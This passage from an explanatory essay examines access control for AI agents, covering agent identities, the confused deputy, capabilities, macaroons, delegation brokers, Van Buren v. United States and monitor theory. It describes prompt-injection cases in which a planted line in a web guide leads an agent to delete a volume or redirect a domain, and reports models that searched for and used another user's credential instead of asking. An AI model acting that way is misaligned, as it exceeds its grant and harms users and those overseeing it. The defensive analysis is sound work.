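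Whether the benefits justify the work depends on the agent. A separate identity is worth managing for a disk agent that runs for months and can delete production data. But the work grows with the number of identities, and companies already have many for software. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million such identities, which found 144 for every human one. A company that creates an identity for each short-lived agent needs software to create and remove those identities, or it will end up with a long list of accounts that nobody recognises.

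Private users have a different problem, because no administrator registers the agents they install at home. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, is looking at ways to issue credentials to agents and bind them to their users, but that this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their own credentials unless the secure method is also easy. Giving every agent an identity is a reasonable aim, but at present it is practical mainly for agents that an organisation deploys itself.

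### Why identified does not mean restricted

The third step of the argument concludes only that an agent *can* have tighter limits. It is easy to read this as meaning that an agent with its own identity does have them. Four versions of Mary's domain job show the difference:

```
Mary herself:                           { edit records, delete volumes }
Agent using Mary's key:                 { edit records, delete volumes }
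Agent with own identity, same role:     { edit records, delete volumes }
Agent with own identity, smaller role:  { edit records }
```

In the third line, the log records the agent's identity correctly, but IAM still lets it delete the booking volume. Only the smaller role in the fourth line prevents the deletion. The Entra agent that an administrator has made an Owner is a real example of the third line. Likewise, a mark from an AWS MCP server doesn't affect access until somebody writes a policy that checks for it.

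Giving an agent its own identity probably leads to narrower access in practice. IAM denies requests by default, so a new principal starts with almost no access, whereas an agent using Mary's key starts with all of hers. Google's agent identities, for example, begin with basic permissions such as using models and writing their own logs, and somebody then has to decide what else the agent may do. But an administrator in a hurry could give the agent the same role as Mary.

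The default also helps less when the agent works through delegation. If the service checks only the subject's permissions, the disk agent regains Mary's full access as soon as she approves a token with a broad scope. The "act" claim would record that the agent was acting on her behalf, but it would not stop the agent from deleting her database.

Restricting an agent does not require a separate identity either. An agent that impersonates Mary with a read-only token cannot delete anything, even though the log shows only her name. The read-only token would protect her disks better than giving the agent its own identity and her whole role, but the separate identity would make it easier to find out afterwards what had happened to them.

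Like a session policy, the smaller role in the fourth line does not restrict other credentials on the machine. If the agent finds Mary's access key and signs the deletion with it, IAM will allow the request and the log will again show that Mary deleted the volume.

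## Permission, authority and the confused deputy

The smaller role that stops Mary's agent from deleting a volume may not be enough, because the agent can sometimes get another program to delete it. Suppose the agent has its own identity and is allowed to edit domain records and label volumes. The company also runs a clean-up program under a separate role, and every morning at three it deletes all volumes labelled "retired". If the agent puts that label on the booking volume, the clean-up program will delete the volume on its next run, and the log will show the deletion under that program.

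```
Agent's permissions:             { edit records, label volumes }
Clean-up program's permissions:  { list volumes, delete volumes }
Agent's authority:               { edit records, label volumes, delete volumes }
```

A permission allows one operation on a resource, while authority is all the effects a principal can cause with its permissions, directly or through other programs. The distinction comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Alan Karp, who works on access control, gave an example in Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read a website's home page file, but the server shows its contents to anyone who visits. Visitors therefore have the authority to read those contents, so nobody should keep secrets in the file.

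An agent's authority can change while its permissions stay the same. If a developer rewrites the clean-up program so that it waits for a manager's approval, the agent can no longer delete a volume just by labelling it, even though nobody has edited the agent's role.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate a principal's authority. An administrator can look only at the permissions and assume every program will do the worst it can. Here, the agent can influence a program that has permission to delete any volume, so the agent might be able to delete any volume. An administrator who also reads the clean-up program's code gets a tighter estimate, because the code deletes only labelled volumes. If the program that the agent influences is itself an AI agent, reading its code helps much less, so the administrator has to rely on the worst case.

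Miller and Shapiro point out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either the fewest permissions or the least authority. Mary's agent, for example, has few permissions but can still destroy the booking data.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case of a program with more authority than anyone intended. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run.

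1. Tymshare installed the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It changed the compiler to write them to a file called STAT in SYSX, and gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in that directory.
3. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
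4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed it.
6. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

The user had no permission to write to BILL, but had the authority to overwrite it by way of the compiler.

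Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, since that code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Checking file names would not have been a good repair. If the compiler refused every name in SYSX, it would block people who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, the check would need updating whenever Tymshare put another sensitive file in the directory.

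He argues that the compiler had rights from two sources. Its licence let it write the statistics, and the user who ran it lent it the right to write that user's own files. A request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which right it was using, and the operating system accepted whichever was sufficient. The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others, in this case Tymshare and the user, but it did not keep their rights separate.

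Tymshare first tried adding a command that let a program "switch hats", or select one of its two rights before making a request. The attempt to open BILL would have failed with the user's right selected. But some applications needed more than two rights, and programs also had rights over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

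*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the case to four conditions. In slightly simplified form, with U for the user, D for the deputy and p for a permission, they are:

```
1. U does not have p.
2. D has p.
3. U sends D a request.
4. D uses p as a consequence of the request.
```

All four conditions hold for the billing file. They also hold for the statistics file, which the user could not write to but which the compiler updated whenever somebody ran it, as Tymshare wanted. The conditions describe indirect authority in general, including the useful kind, because they leave out whether anybody intended the user to have this effect. Mark Miller includes intent in the *Permity* thread, where he calls the confused deputy one form of excess authority, in which a participant gets more authority than intended.

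### An agent that reads a web page

Mary asks her agent to point the booking domain at a new server, following the hosting company's online guide. Somebody has added an instruction to the guide for AI agents to delete the old server's volume first. The model treats this as a step in the task, so the agent looks up the volume's ID and runs the deletion command. The command-line tool signs the request with Mary's key, and AWS allows it. Whoever edited the guide has no account at Mary's company but has used her permission to delete a volume.

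As at Tymshare, one party chose the target and another supplied the permission to act on it. But the agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler received the user's file name in a fixed place, so its code could always distinguish it from the name of its own statistics file. A language model has no equally reliable way to distinguish Mary's instruction from the guide. Having the agent choose which authority to use for each action would therefore not help much, because a line in the guide that gets the model to delete a volume could also get it to select Mary's authority for the deletion.

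*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" for a different situation. An employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to show her everyone's salary, and the agent, which has administrative access, does so. Checking the employee's own permissions would prevent this. The same check would not protect Mary, because she has permission to delete the volume and the request came from a stranger.

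### Requests that carry their own rights

Hardy's solution was the capability, which identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would use the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A user who could not write to BILL would not have a capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

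Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two commands that both copy a file on a Unix system:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` the names of two files. `cp` has to open them itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the open files to the program `cat`. `cat` needs no other access for this job, although today's systems still run it with the user's full access.

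Lampson also used the word "capabilities", for the entries in one row of his access matrix. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that a row is not enough to prevent Hardy's problem, because a program still has ambient authority if the system looks up its row automatically. They argue that each request should carry a particular right, and that ideally nobody should be able to name a resource without having the right to use it.

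Suppose the only credential Mary's agent holds is a capability to edit the booking domain's record. The altered guide can still lead the model to try to delete the volume, but the attempt fails because the volume's ID doesn't give the agent the right to delete it.

If the agent also holds a capability for deleting the volume, perhaps left over from an earlier job, the guide may lead the agent to use it. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works. The agent at PocketOS did something like this with Crane's domain token.

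Capabilities also suit agents that exist only briefly. Miller and colleagues observe that access lists require a fairly stable set of names, so in practice systems that use them grant access to user accounts instead of individual running programs. Mary could hand a capability to an agent that started a minute ago, without anyone first registering the agent or adding its name to a policy.

### A chain of macaroons

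Attenuation means narrowing a grant when passing it on, so that the receiver never holds more authority than the giver. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, the macaroon, that contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat and pass on the result without contacting the service that issued it. By contrast, narrowing a grant with AWS's session policies or OAuth token exchange requires a request to a server each time.

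The signature uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Somebody who sees the message and the code cannot work out the key. Suppose that Mary's disks are at a provider that accepts macaroons, and that K is a secret key known only to the provider. Her agent passes part of the clean-up to a second agent, which passes one deletion to a script:

```
Provider issues token 7731 to Mary
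    s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7731")
Mary adds a restriction and passes the token to her agent
    s1 = HMAC(s0, "volume is test-1, test-2 or test-3")
The agent adds a restriction and passes it to the second agent
    s2 = HMAC(s1, "volume is test-2")
The second agent adds a restriction and passes it to the script
    s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 11:00")
```

Each signature is the key for computing the next one. The script receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s3, but none of the earlier signatures. When the script sends a request to delete test-2, the provider repeats the four calculations, starting from K, and compares the result with s3. If they match, the provider checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

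If the script tried to delete test-1, the second restriction would prevent it. To remove that restriction, the script would need a valid signature for the shortened chain:

```
HMAC(s1, "time is before 11:00")
```

This calculation requires s1, which the script cannot derive from s3. The script could add the line "volume is anything", but the request would still have to satisfy every restriction, including "volume is test-2".

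A restriction can also require proof from another service. Mary could require a fresh statement from her company's login server that she is still signed in, and the provider would reject the token without one.

Macaroons have some practical drawbacks. They are bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one within its restrictions. Only a service that knows K can verify the signature. Madden's (2024) slides on the technique list the lack of a standard as a reason not to use it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a chain for AI agents in which each agent signs the narrower grant it passes on. To verify a request, the system checks every link from the last agent back to the original grant, including whether anybody has revoked it.

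### Revocation and review

Miller and colleagues argue that access granted through a capability can be revoked, despite the common objection that nobody can take a capability back. They agree that an administrator can delete Bob's name from an access list, whereas only Bob can remove a capability from his collection. To make access revocable, they recommend a method that dates from 1974. Mary gives her agent a capability for a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the volume, instead of one for the volume itself. She keeps a second capability, which turns the forwarder off. Once she uses it, the agent still holds its capability but can no longer reach the volume with it, and neither can any program to which the agent gave a copy.

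Another objection is that capabilities spread without control, since anyone who holds one can pass it on. Miller and colleagues reply that in most real capability systems, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a capability for reaching Bob. An administrator can therefore keep something from Bob by making sure that no chain of programs connects him to it. They cite KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped develop, as a working example.

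Both replies are convincing for systems in which the operating system or programming language controls how capabilities move. Miller and colleagues concede that the objections are correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys. A macaroon resembles such a key because it is a string of characters, and an agent that can send an email can include a macaroon in it. Such tokens therefore need other means of revocation. Birgisson and colleagues suggest lifetimes as short as a few seconds, or restrictions that require a fresh proof from a service that tracks revoked tokens.

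Reviewing who holds which capabilities is a harder problem. An administrator can look up in IAM who has permission to delete the booking volume, whereas capabilities may be scattered among many programs. *Capability Myths Demolished* does not answer this objection directly. Its argument about spread lets an administrator work out how far a capability could travel, but not which programs hold it now.

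Access lists show permissions but not authority, so they are less complete than they look. IAM would show that Mary is allowed to delete the volume, but not that an agent can add a label that makes the clean-up program delete it.

A central register can solve much of this for capabilities. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records each capability's holder, its limits and the capability it came from. Revoking one also disables all those derived from it. In five tests, an agent tried to finish a task after somebody had cancelled it. A fixed list of allowed destinations let all five attempts through, but DelegateGuard blocked them. The drawback is that every action has to pass through the monitor, which cannot record or revoke a credential that an agent uses elsewhere.

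### The hijacked-agent standard

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a demanding standard for such systems. Even if an attacker completely controls what an agent's model produces, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, must be unable to use a stolen credential away from the program that received it, and must leave a record that investigators can trace. The standard is sensible because a system that meets it does not depend on the model recognising every malicious instruction.

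Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from the standard. These include narrowing the grant at each step, binding tokens to their holders and making access decisions outside the model. They then assessed three software kits for building agents, along with MCP's authorisation rules:

| Framework | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | ran it with a scripted agent | none |
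| CrewAI | inspected the code | none |
| AutoGen | inspected the code | none |
| MCP | read the specification | one fully, five partly |

MCP fully met only the requirement for short-lived tokens, and it had no rule for narrowing a grant from one agent to the next. Another table in the paper rates MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit. None of the three kits claims to be an authorisation system, so a row of "none" is less damning than it looks, but developers who want these limits have to add them.

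Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a narrower token bound to the receiving agent and checks every tool call against it. They tested the broker in 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In each scenario, an attacker took control of an agent that had been given a small part of a larger task. The compromised agent could perform all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's tokens.

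Both numbers follow from the design of the test. The first is the number of actions in the environment, because the token allows all of them, and the second, 1.5, is the average size of the delegated task. Dantuluri and Sundi accept that the ratio depends on the environment. They put more weight on the second number not growing with the environment, which is a real advantage of narrow tokens. The test shows that the broker enforced the limits it received, but it cannot show how much narrow tokens would reduce the damage in a real company.

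The scenarios also supplied the correct task scope in advance. In practice, someone has to work out that scope, and mistakes can let attacks through. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to otherwise correct grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the correct grants.

There are other reasons for caution. The test did not use a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the frameworks they examined. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

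Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies also needs a qualification. They define the threat as an agent that is authorised to do something but does it for an unintended purpose. The broker has to allow any action within the agent's grant, so it can only have blocked attacks that required an action outside the grant.

### Misuse within a grant

A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user gives an agent for a task, and any conditions attached. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that cryptographic attenuation stops later delegation from expanding a grant, but that choosing the grant may depend on a model. Even a well-chosen grant leaves the agent some freedom, and Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with that freedom.

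The tests of DelegateGuard used live but small models. Given malicious instructions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. In a longer test with several turns of conversation, confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it.

All nine leaks happened in the same job, in which an agent reviewed code that contained an undisclosed security flaw and posted its comments publicly. The agent was supposed to post comments, but it revealed the flaw in them.

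Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can avoid the problem. Their monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, on what category of data and to which destination, but not the content. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains the secret when everything it checks is the same. They recommend adding a content check where outsiders can see the result. The simple content filter they tried stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

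The same thing can happen to Mary with a much narrower grant. She gives her agent a macaroon that only allows it to edit the booking domain's record, but somebody has replaced the server address in the guide with their own. Mary could have restricted the macaroon to the correct address, but she expected the agent to find it. The agent edits the record as she asked, with a token she made for that purpose, and her customers' bookings go to a stranger's server.

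## Authority and appropriate intent

The provider accepted the edit that sent Mary's customers to a stranger's server, and her grant covered it, but she did not want it. Anything an agent does raises the same three questions:

- Permission: does the service accept this operation with this credential?
- Grant: did the user hand this part of their authority to the agent for this task?
- Intent: did the user mean this to happen?

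An administrator can look up permissions in the policies and the token. The grant consists of what Mary told the agent, including any settings she chose and requests she approved. Only Mary knows her intent, so others must infer it from her words and the circumstances.

Mary's grant to the agent can differ from her intent. She let the agent choose the server's address because she didn't know it, so her grant covered addresses she would have rejected. She can also intend an action she has not yet granted, as when she wants an old disk deleted but has told the agent to ask before deleting anything.

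In the definition that Zhou and Zhang use, the organisation's policies limit what a user can grant, even if no administrator has built those policies into the access check. IAM may therefore permit actions that the user cannot authorise.

### Six cases

The table applies the three questions to six things that Mary's agent might do.

| Case | Permission | Grant | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary asks for a domain change, and the agent deletes the booking volume to get past an error | yes | no | no |
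| A line that somebody planted in an online guide leads the agent to delete the old server's volume | yes | no | no |
| Mary says "clean up the test disks", and the agent also deletes a test disk with results she still needs | yes | unclear | no |
| Mary asks for the removal of a disk that only Bob may delete, and the agent deletes it with Bob's access key | yes, as Bob | no | yes |
| Mary asks for her neighbour's bookings, which company rules let staff look up only to help a customer | yes | no | yes |
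| Mary asks the agent to delete a retired volume, but its role does not include deletion | no | yes | yes |

IAM allows five of the six actions and refuses one, which Mary wanted and was entitled to request. A refusal can also lead to a request like the deletion with Bob's key. The agent at PocketOS, for example, started looking for another token after it ran into a credential mismatch.

The permission used for that deletion was Bob's, Mary could not grant it, and the log will show Bob's name. But the deletion did exactly what Mary asked, so she will be satisfied if she only checks the result. In the case of the neighbour's bookings, the only wrong thing the agent does is what Mary told it to do, so even a system that perfectly matched the agent's actions to her intent would allow the request.

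The three questions classify an action but don't explain why it happened. The answers are the same for the domain change and the planted line, although the agent's own choice caused one deletion and a stranger caused the other.

Whether the clean-up was within the grant depends on how one reads Mary's sentence. The disk was a test disk, so her words covered it. But she would probably say that anybody could have seen the results were still in use. Courts have long had to settle disputes like this between employers and their human assistants.

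### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency deals with people who act on behalf of others. Lawyers call the person who gives the instructions the principal, which is confusing here because IAM uses that word for the caller, so "employer" and "assistant" are clearer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

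- An assistant has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the employer has said or done, that the employer wants him to do it.
- An assistant has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that he may act for the employer, and the belief goes back to something the employer said or did.

Suppose a company makes Tom its buyer and tells him privately to get approval for anything over $5,000. Tom orders an $8,000 server from a regular supplier who doesn't know about the limit. He had no actual authority to place the order, but he had apparent authority, so the company generally has to pay the supplier. It can then try to recover its loss from Tom.

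A working credential is a little like apparent authority. Mary's company gave her the key, and AWS accepts requests made with it regardless of what she told her agent. The comparison fails when the outsider has reason for suspicion. A supplier who knew about Tom's limit could not rely on his apparent authority, but IAM allows any request that matches its policies, even one that a person would find odd.

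Actual authority is closer to the grant. It depends on what an assistant could reasonably believe Mary wanted, which lies somewhere between her literal words and her private wishes. In the clean-up, deleting the disk with the results was within the grant if nothing distinguished it from the others, because a careful assistant might have deleted it too, but not if it was labelled "keep until December".

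This test needs some adaptation for software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, and it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to hold a reasonable belief. Investigators can still ask what a competent person would have understood from the same text, but IAM could not apply that standard to a request in a few milliseconds.

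The law also lets an employer approve an act afterwards, which is called ratification. The company could decide it wants Tom's server after all. Ratification is less useful to Mary, because her decision comes too late to save a disk the agent has already deleted.

Ibrahim and Li borrow from contract law, where delegation means transferring a duty. They want a delegation to an AI agent to state under what constraints and for what purposes the agent may act. Their example constraints are conditions that a computer can test, which is much harder to do for a purpose. They include an expiry after ten seconds, the use of secure hardware, and a rule that an agent may read an employee's mailbox only inside the company's network.

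### Van Buren v. United States

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who used a valid credential for an improper purpose. Nathan Van Buren, who worked in Georgia, was allowed to search a licence plate database for law enforcement purposes. An acquaintance offered him around $5,000 to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer, and Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own login. The FBI had arranged the offer and created the database entry as part of a sting.

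Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Under the Act, people exceed their authorised access if they are allowed to use a computer but use it to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". A jury convicted him, and he received 18 months in prison.

The government argued that a person's entitlement to information depended on the circumstances. On its reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it again for help with a job application to a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading by six votes to three. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, a test the majority called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Van Buren was entitled to retrieve licence-plate records, so retrieving one for a bad reason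 did not violate that part of the Act.

Much of the opinion concerns the word "so", which the majority took to mean "by using a computer one is authorised to access". The majority also pointed out that the 1984 version of the law mentioned the purposes of access and that Congress later removed the reference. Many employers allow work computers only for business, and the majority worried that if breaking such a rule were a crime, an employee who read the news at work would be a criminal.

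Justice Thomas, in dissent, compared Van Buren to a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. He also objected that an employee who deletes every file on a computer just before resigning would escape the Act, as long as the employee would have been allowed to delete each one in some circumstance. Mary's permission to delete the booking volume is similar, because she needs it on the day she retires the service but it also works on every other day.

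Another of his examples, from a summary of tort law, resembles a hijacked agent. A landowner lets a neighbour draw water from a spring for the neighbour's own use, but refuses a third person. If the neighbour fetches water at the third person's request, this is trespass, even though the path and bucket are the same as before.

The dissent describes ordinary ideas about permission better, but the majority had a good reason not to attach prison sentences to them. The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting one criminal statute. It did not hold that Van Buren was free to sell searches, and it said he had plainly broken his department's policy. In the table's terms, he had permission but no grant. The court also left open whether a written rule can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can. The answer would matter to a company that tells its staff to keep agents out of a folder but doesn't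 lock it.

Prosecutors could show why Van Buren ran the search because the FBI had arranged it, and they had evidence that his department had trained him not to use the database for personal purposes. The database received only a valid login and a plate number.

### Declaring a purpose

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed making the purpose part of each request. The database would store, with each kind of personal information, the purposes for which the company collected it. Each query would have to state a purpose, and the database would answer only if that purpose fit the stored ones. A bookseller could use a customer's address to deliver an order but not to recommend books, unless the customer had agreed to that too.

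Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, worked out the check in more detail. They arrange purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Mary's company might use this one for its booking records:

```
any purpose
    operations
        customer support
        moving the service
    marketing
        email offers
        market research
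```

Each item of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. A request passes if its purpose meets two conditions:

```
1. It is an allowed purpose, or lies below one in the tree.
2. It is not a prohibited purpose, and lies neither above nor below one.
```

Suppose a customer allows operations and marketing but prohibits email offers. A request for customer support passes because it lies below operations, and a request for market research also passes. A request for "marketing" in general fails because it lies above email offers and might include them.

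The check depends on how the system determines the user's purpose. Byun and Li consider letting users declare it, registering a purpose for each application, and inferring it from context. They choose to have users declare it, and the system checks the declaration against the user's role and other attributes. It would reject a marketing assistant's claim to be doing customer support, but accept the same claim from a support worker who was looking up a neighbour.

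If the database had required a purpose, Van Buren would presumably have typed "investigation". The database would have accepted this, but its records would then have contained his false statement. A declared purpose therefore helps more with honest mistakes and later investigations than against a determined liar.

### What a monitor can check

The theory of security monitors makes more precise what all these difficulties have in common. The basic result comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), in which the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. He calls this execution monitoring, and it includes firewalls and most access checks in operating systems.

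An execution is a sequence of steps, and a policy separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. The policy judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others that might have happened.
2. If the steps so far are unacceptable, nothing that follows can make them acceptable. The monitor cannot wait to find out, because the program might stop there.
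3. Every unacceptable execution becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are "safety properties", which require that some bad thing never happens. Ordinary access control qualifies, because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. So does a rule against sending any message after reading a file, even though each step is harmless by itself. A rule requiring a seller to eventually deliver what a customer has paid for does not qualify, because a monitor can stop a program but cannot make it deliver.

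A monitor also cannot determine whether secrecy has been preserved, because it observes only one execution. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

Schneider's proof is about executions rather than intentions, but it suggests an argument about them. Let *a* be the complete sequence of an agent's steps, and let *i* be what Mary meant. A monitor computes a decision D(*a*). If Mary wanted the booking volume gone, the sequence deserves approval, and if she only wanted a domain change, it does not:

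```
right(a, i1) = allow
right(a, i2) = deny
D(a) has one value, so it is wrong for i1 or for i2
```

The argument from identical requests, which was about two single calls to IAM, also applies to sequences of calls. Watching the agent for longer may reveal a suspicious pattern, but it won't help tell the two cases apart if the whole sequence is the same in both.

Instead of "delete only what Mary wants gone", a monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as "never delete a volume". Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy still enforces the original one but may stop acceptable executions, and that the extreme case stops everything. In the same way, a role that lacks permission to delete a volume blocks the deletion even when Mary wants it.

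*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a deadline. Mary's changes of mind are similar. If she tells the system at noon that she wants to keep the volume, a monitor can refuse deletions after noon, but it can do nothing about one at 11:55.

### Adding evidence of intent

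The argument assumes that the monitor receives only the agent's steps. Designers can give it more information, but they then need to determine whether that information differs whenever Mary's intent does.

A monitor can sometimes use a declared purpose to judge whether a request is appropriate. If Mary selects "domain change" or "retire service" before the agent starts, the monitor can treat the same deletion differently depending on her choice, as AWS can with a separate session policy for each job. The declaration has to come from Mary or from a program the model cannot influence. If the agent declares the purpose of each request itself, an attacker who plants an instruction to delete something can also instruct the agent to declare a suitable purpose.

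But a declared purpose covers a whole category of actions. Deleting the wrong test disk counts as cleaning up just as deleting the right one does, so the declaration would not have protected the disk with the results.

Several systems use Mary's own instruction, which is more detailed than a category. Task Shield, which Zhou and Zhang describe, checks whether each of the agent's actions contributes to the user's task. It should catch a planted request to delete a volume during a domain change, because the deletion contributes nothing to that change. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a check tests relevance and does not grant authority. Using Bob's key to delete Bob's disk contributes a great deal to Mary's task, but that does not authorize the agent to do it.

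The text of the task also doesn't settle whether Mary intended the clean-up. Suppose the monitor receives the words *w* as well as the steps *a*, and computes D(*a*, *w*). On one day Mary types "clean up the test disks" and means all of them. On another, she types the same words but has forgotten to mention the disk she needs. The steps and the words are the same on both days, so D(*a*, *w*) is also the same, although her intent differs. A model could guess which she means from her earlier messages, and might guess well, but the original mistake also came from a guess.

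Asking Mary is a much better reply. If the system shows her the list of disks before the agent deletes anything, she will say yes on the first day and, if she reads it carefully, no on the second. Her answer is a new input that differs when her intent does. As an objection to the claim that access control can never take account of intent, this succeeds. The access check still tests only her answer, but her answer is usually good evidence. (How well people read such questions in practice is a separate matter.)

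Mary's approval is of little use if the agent can then do something else. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP that ties her approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials, compares the request with the approved description, and carries out the operation only if the two match.

Confirmation fails when Mary doesn't know the right answer. She let the agent find the new server's address because she didn't have it, so she might well approve the stranger's address. Confirmation fails completely when Mary herself intends the misuse. If the system asks whether she really wants her neighbour's bookings, she will say yes, as Van Buren would have. The company needs somebody else to approve such a request.

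So the argument is sound for a monitor that receives only actions, but weaker than it first appears for a system that can also ask questions. No system checks Mary's intent directly, and neither do her colleagues, who have to rely on what she tells them.

### Who may change a grant

During a task, an agent gets information from directories, documents and web pages as well as from Mary, and it would be useless if it had to ignore those other sources. To illustrate the limits on using these sources, Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report and sends it to one approved recipient, the contact at a partner organisation.

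The assistant looks in a trusted directory and finds that the contact is Alice. The grant already allowed it to send the report to the contact, so the directory only identifies the recipient. The assistant then reads a document containing an instruction to copy the report to Bob. Adding Bob as a recipient would expand the grant, and the document has no authority to do that. Only the user, or somebody with the right to approve such changes, can add him.

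Both texts are relevant to sending the report, so a filter that looks for irrelevant instructions might pass the request about Bob. Limiting the form of a source's answer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A single "yes" can still send confidential data out of the organisation, so the source must have the authority to give that approval.

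A user can authorise some changes in advance. For example, Mary could let her agent take instructions from her manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. The agent would then have authority to act on an entry in the list, but not on the same sentence in an email.

This distinction would have protected the old server's volume from the planted line, because an online guide has no authority to add a deletion to Mary's grant. It would not have helped with the planted address. Mary had chosen the guide to identify the new server, much as the directory identifies Alice, and whoever altered the guide misused that role without expanding her grant. An intruder who changed Alice's address in the directory could get the report in the same way. Sources used to settle such choices therefore need their own protection.

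Even a correct grant can get lost on its way to the service. In the same example, the user permits the assistant to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. When it issues a credential, though, it converts the rule into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver the summary to Bob. In simplified form, Zhou and Zhang require that:

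```
{ effects the credentials and checks allow }  ⊆  { effects the approved policy allows }
```

Here the left side contains "send the summary to Bob" and the right side does not. The system can make the opposite error, such as refusing to send mail to Alice, without breaking the rule, and the user then loses only some useful work.

### Models that exceed their authorisation

Most of the cases so far could come from an honest mistake about what Mary wanted. But a model can also go too far when it has the information that should have stopped it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes it as sometimes too eager when using computers, taking risky steps without asking the user first. In one example, the model lacked a login it needed for a task, so it searched for a credential, found an access token that it was aware belonged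 to another user, and used that token instead of asking for a login.

This is the case of Bob's key. The agent at PocketOS ran the same model and also searched for a token, but there is no evidence that it had information about why Crane had created it.

A claim that a model was "aware" of something needs care. It presumably rests on text that the model generated before it acted. Such text is better evidence than the explanation Crane requested after the deletion, but it may not reflect everything that led to the action. Anthropic's examples are credible evidence that the behaviour occurs, since the company has little reason to invent failures of its own product, but they do not show how often it occurs.

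### Misunderstanding, overreach and hijacking

An agent misunderstands when it tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong, as in the clean-up. Better instructions help, and so does having the agent ask before it does anything irreversible. Restricting permissions helps less, because the agent can't clean up without permission to delete disks. A way to restore deleted disks is valuable because people may not notice the mistake until later.

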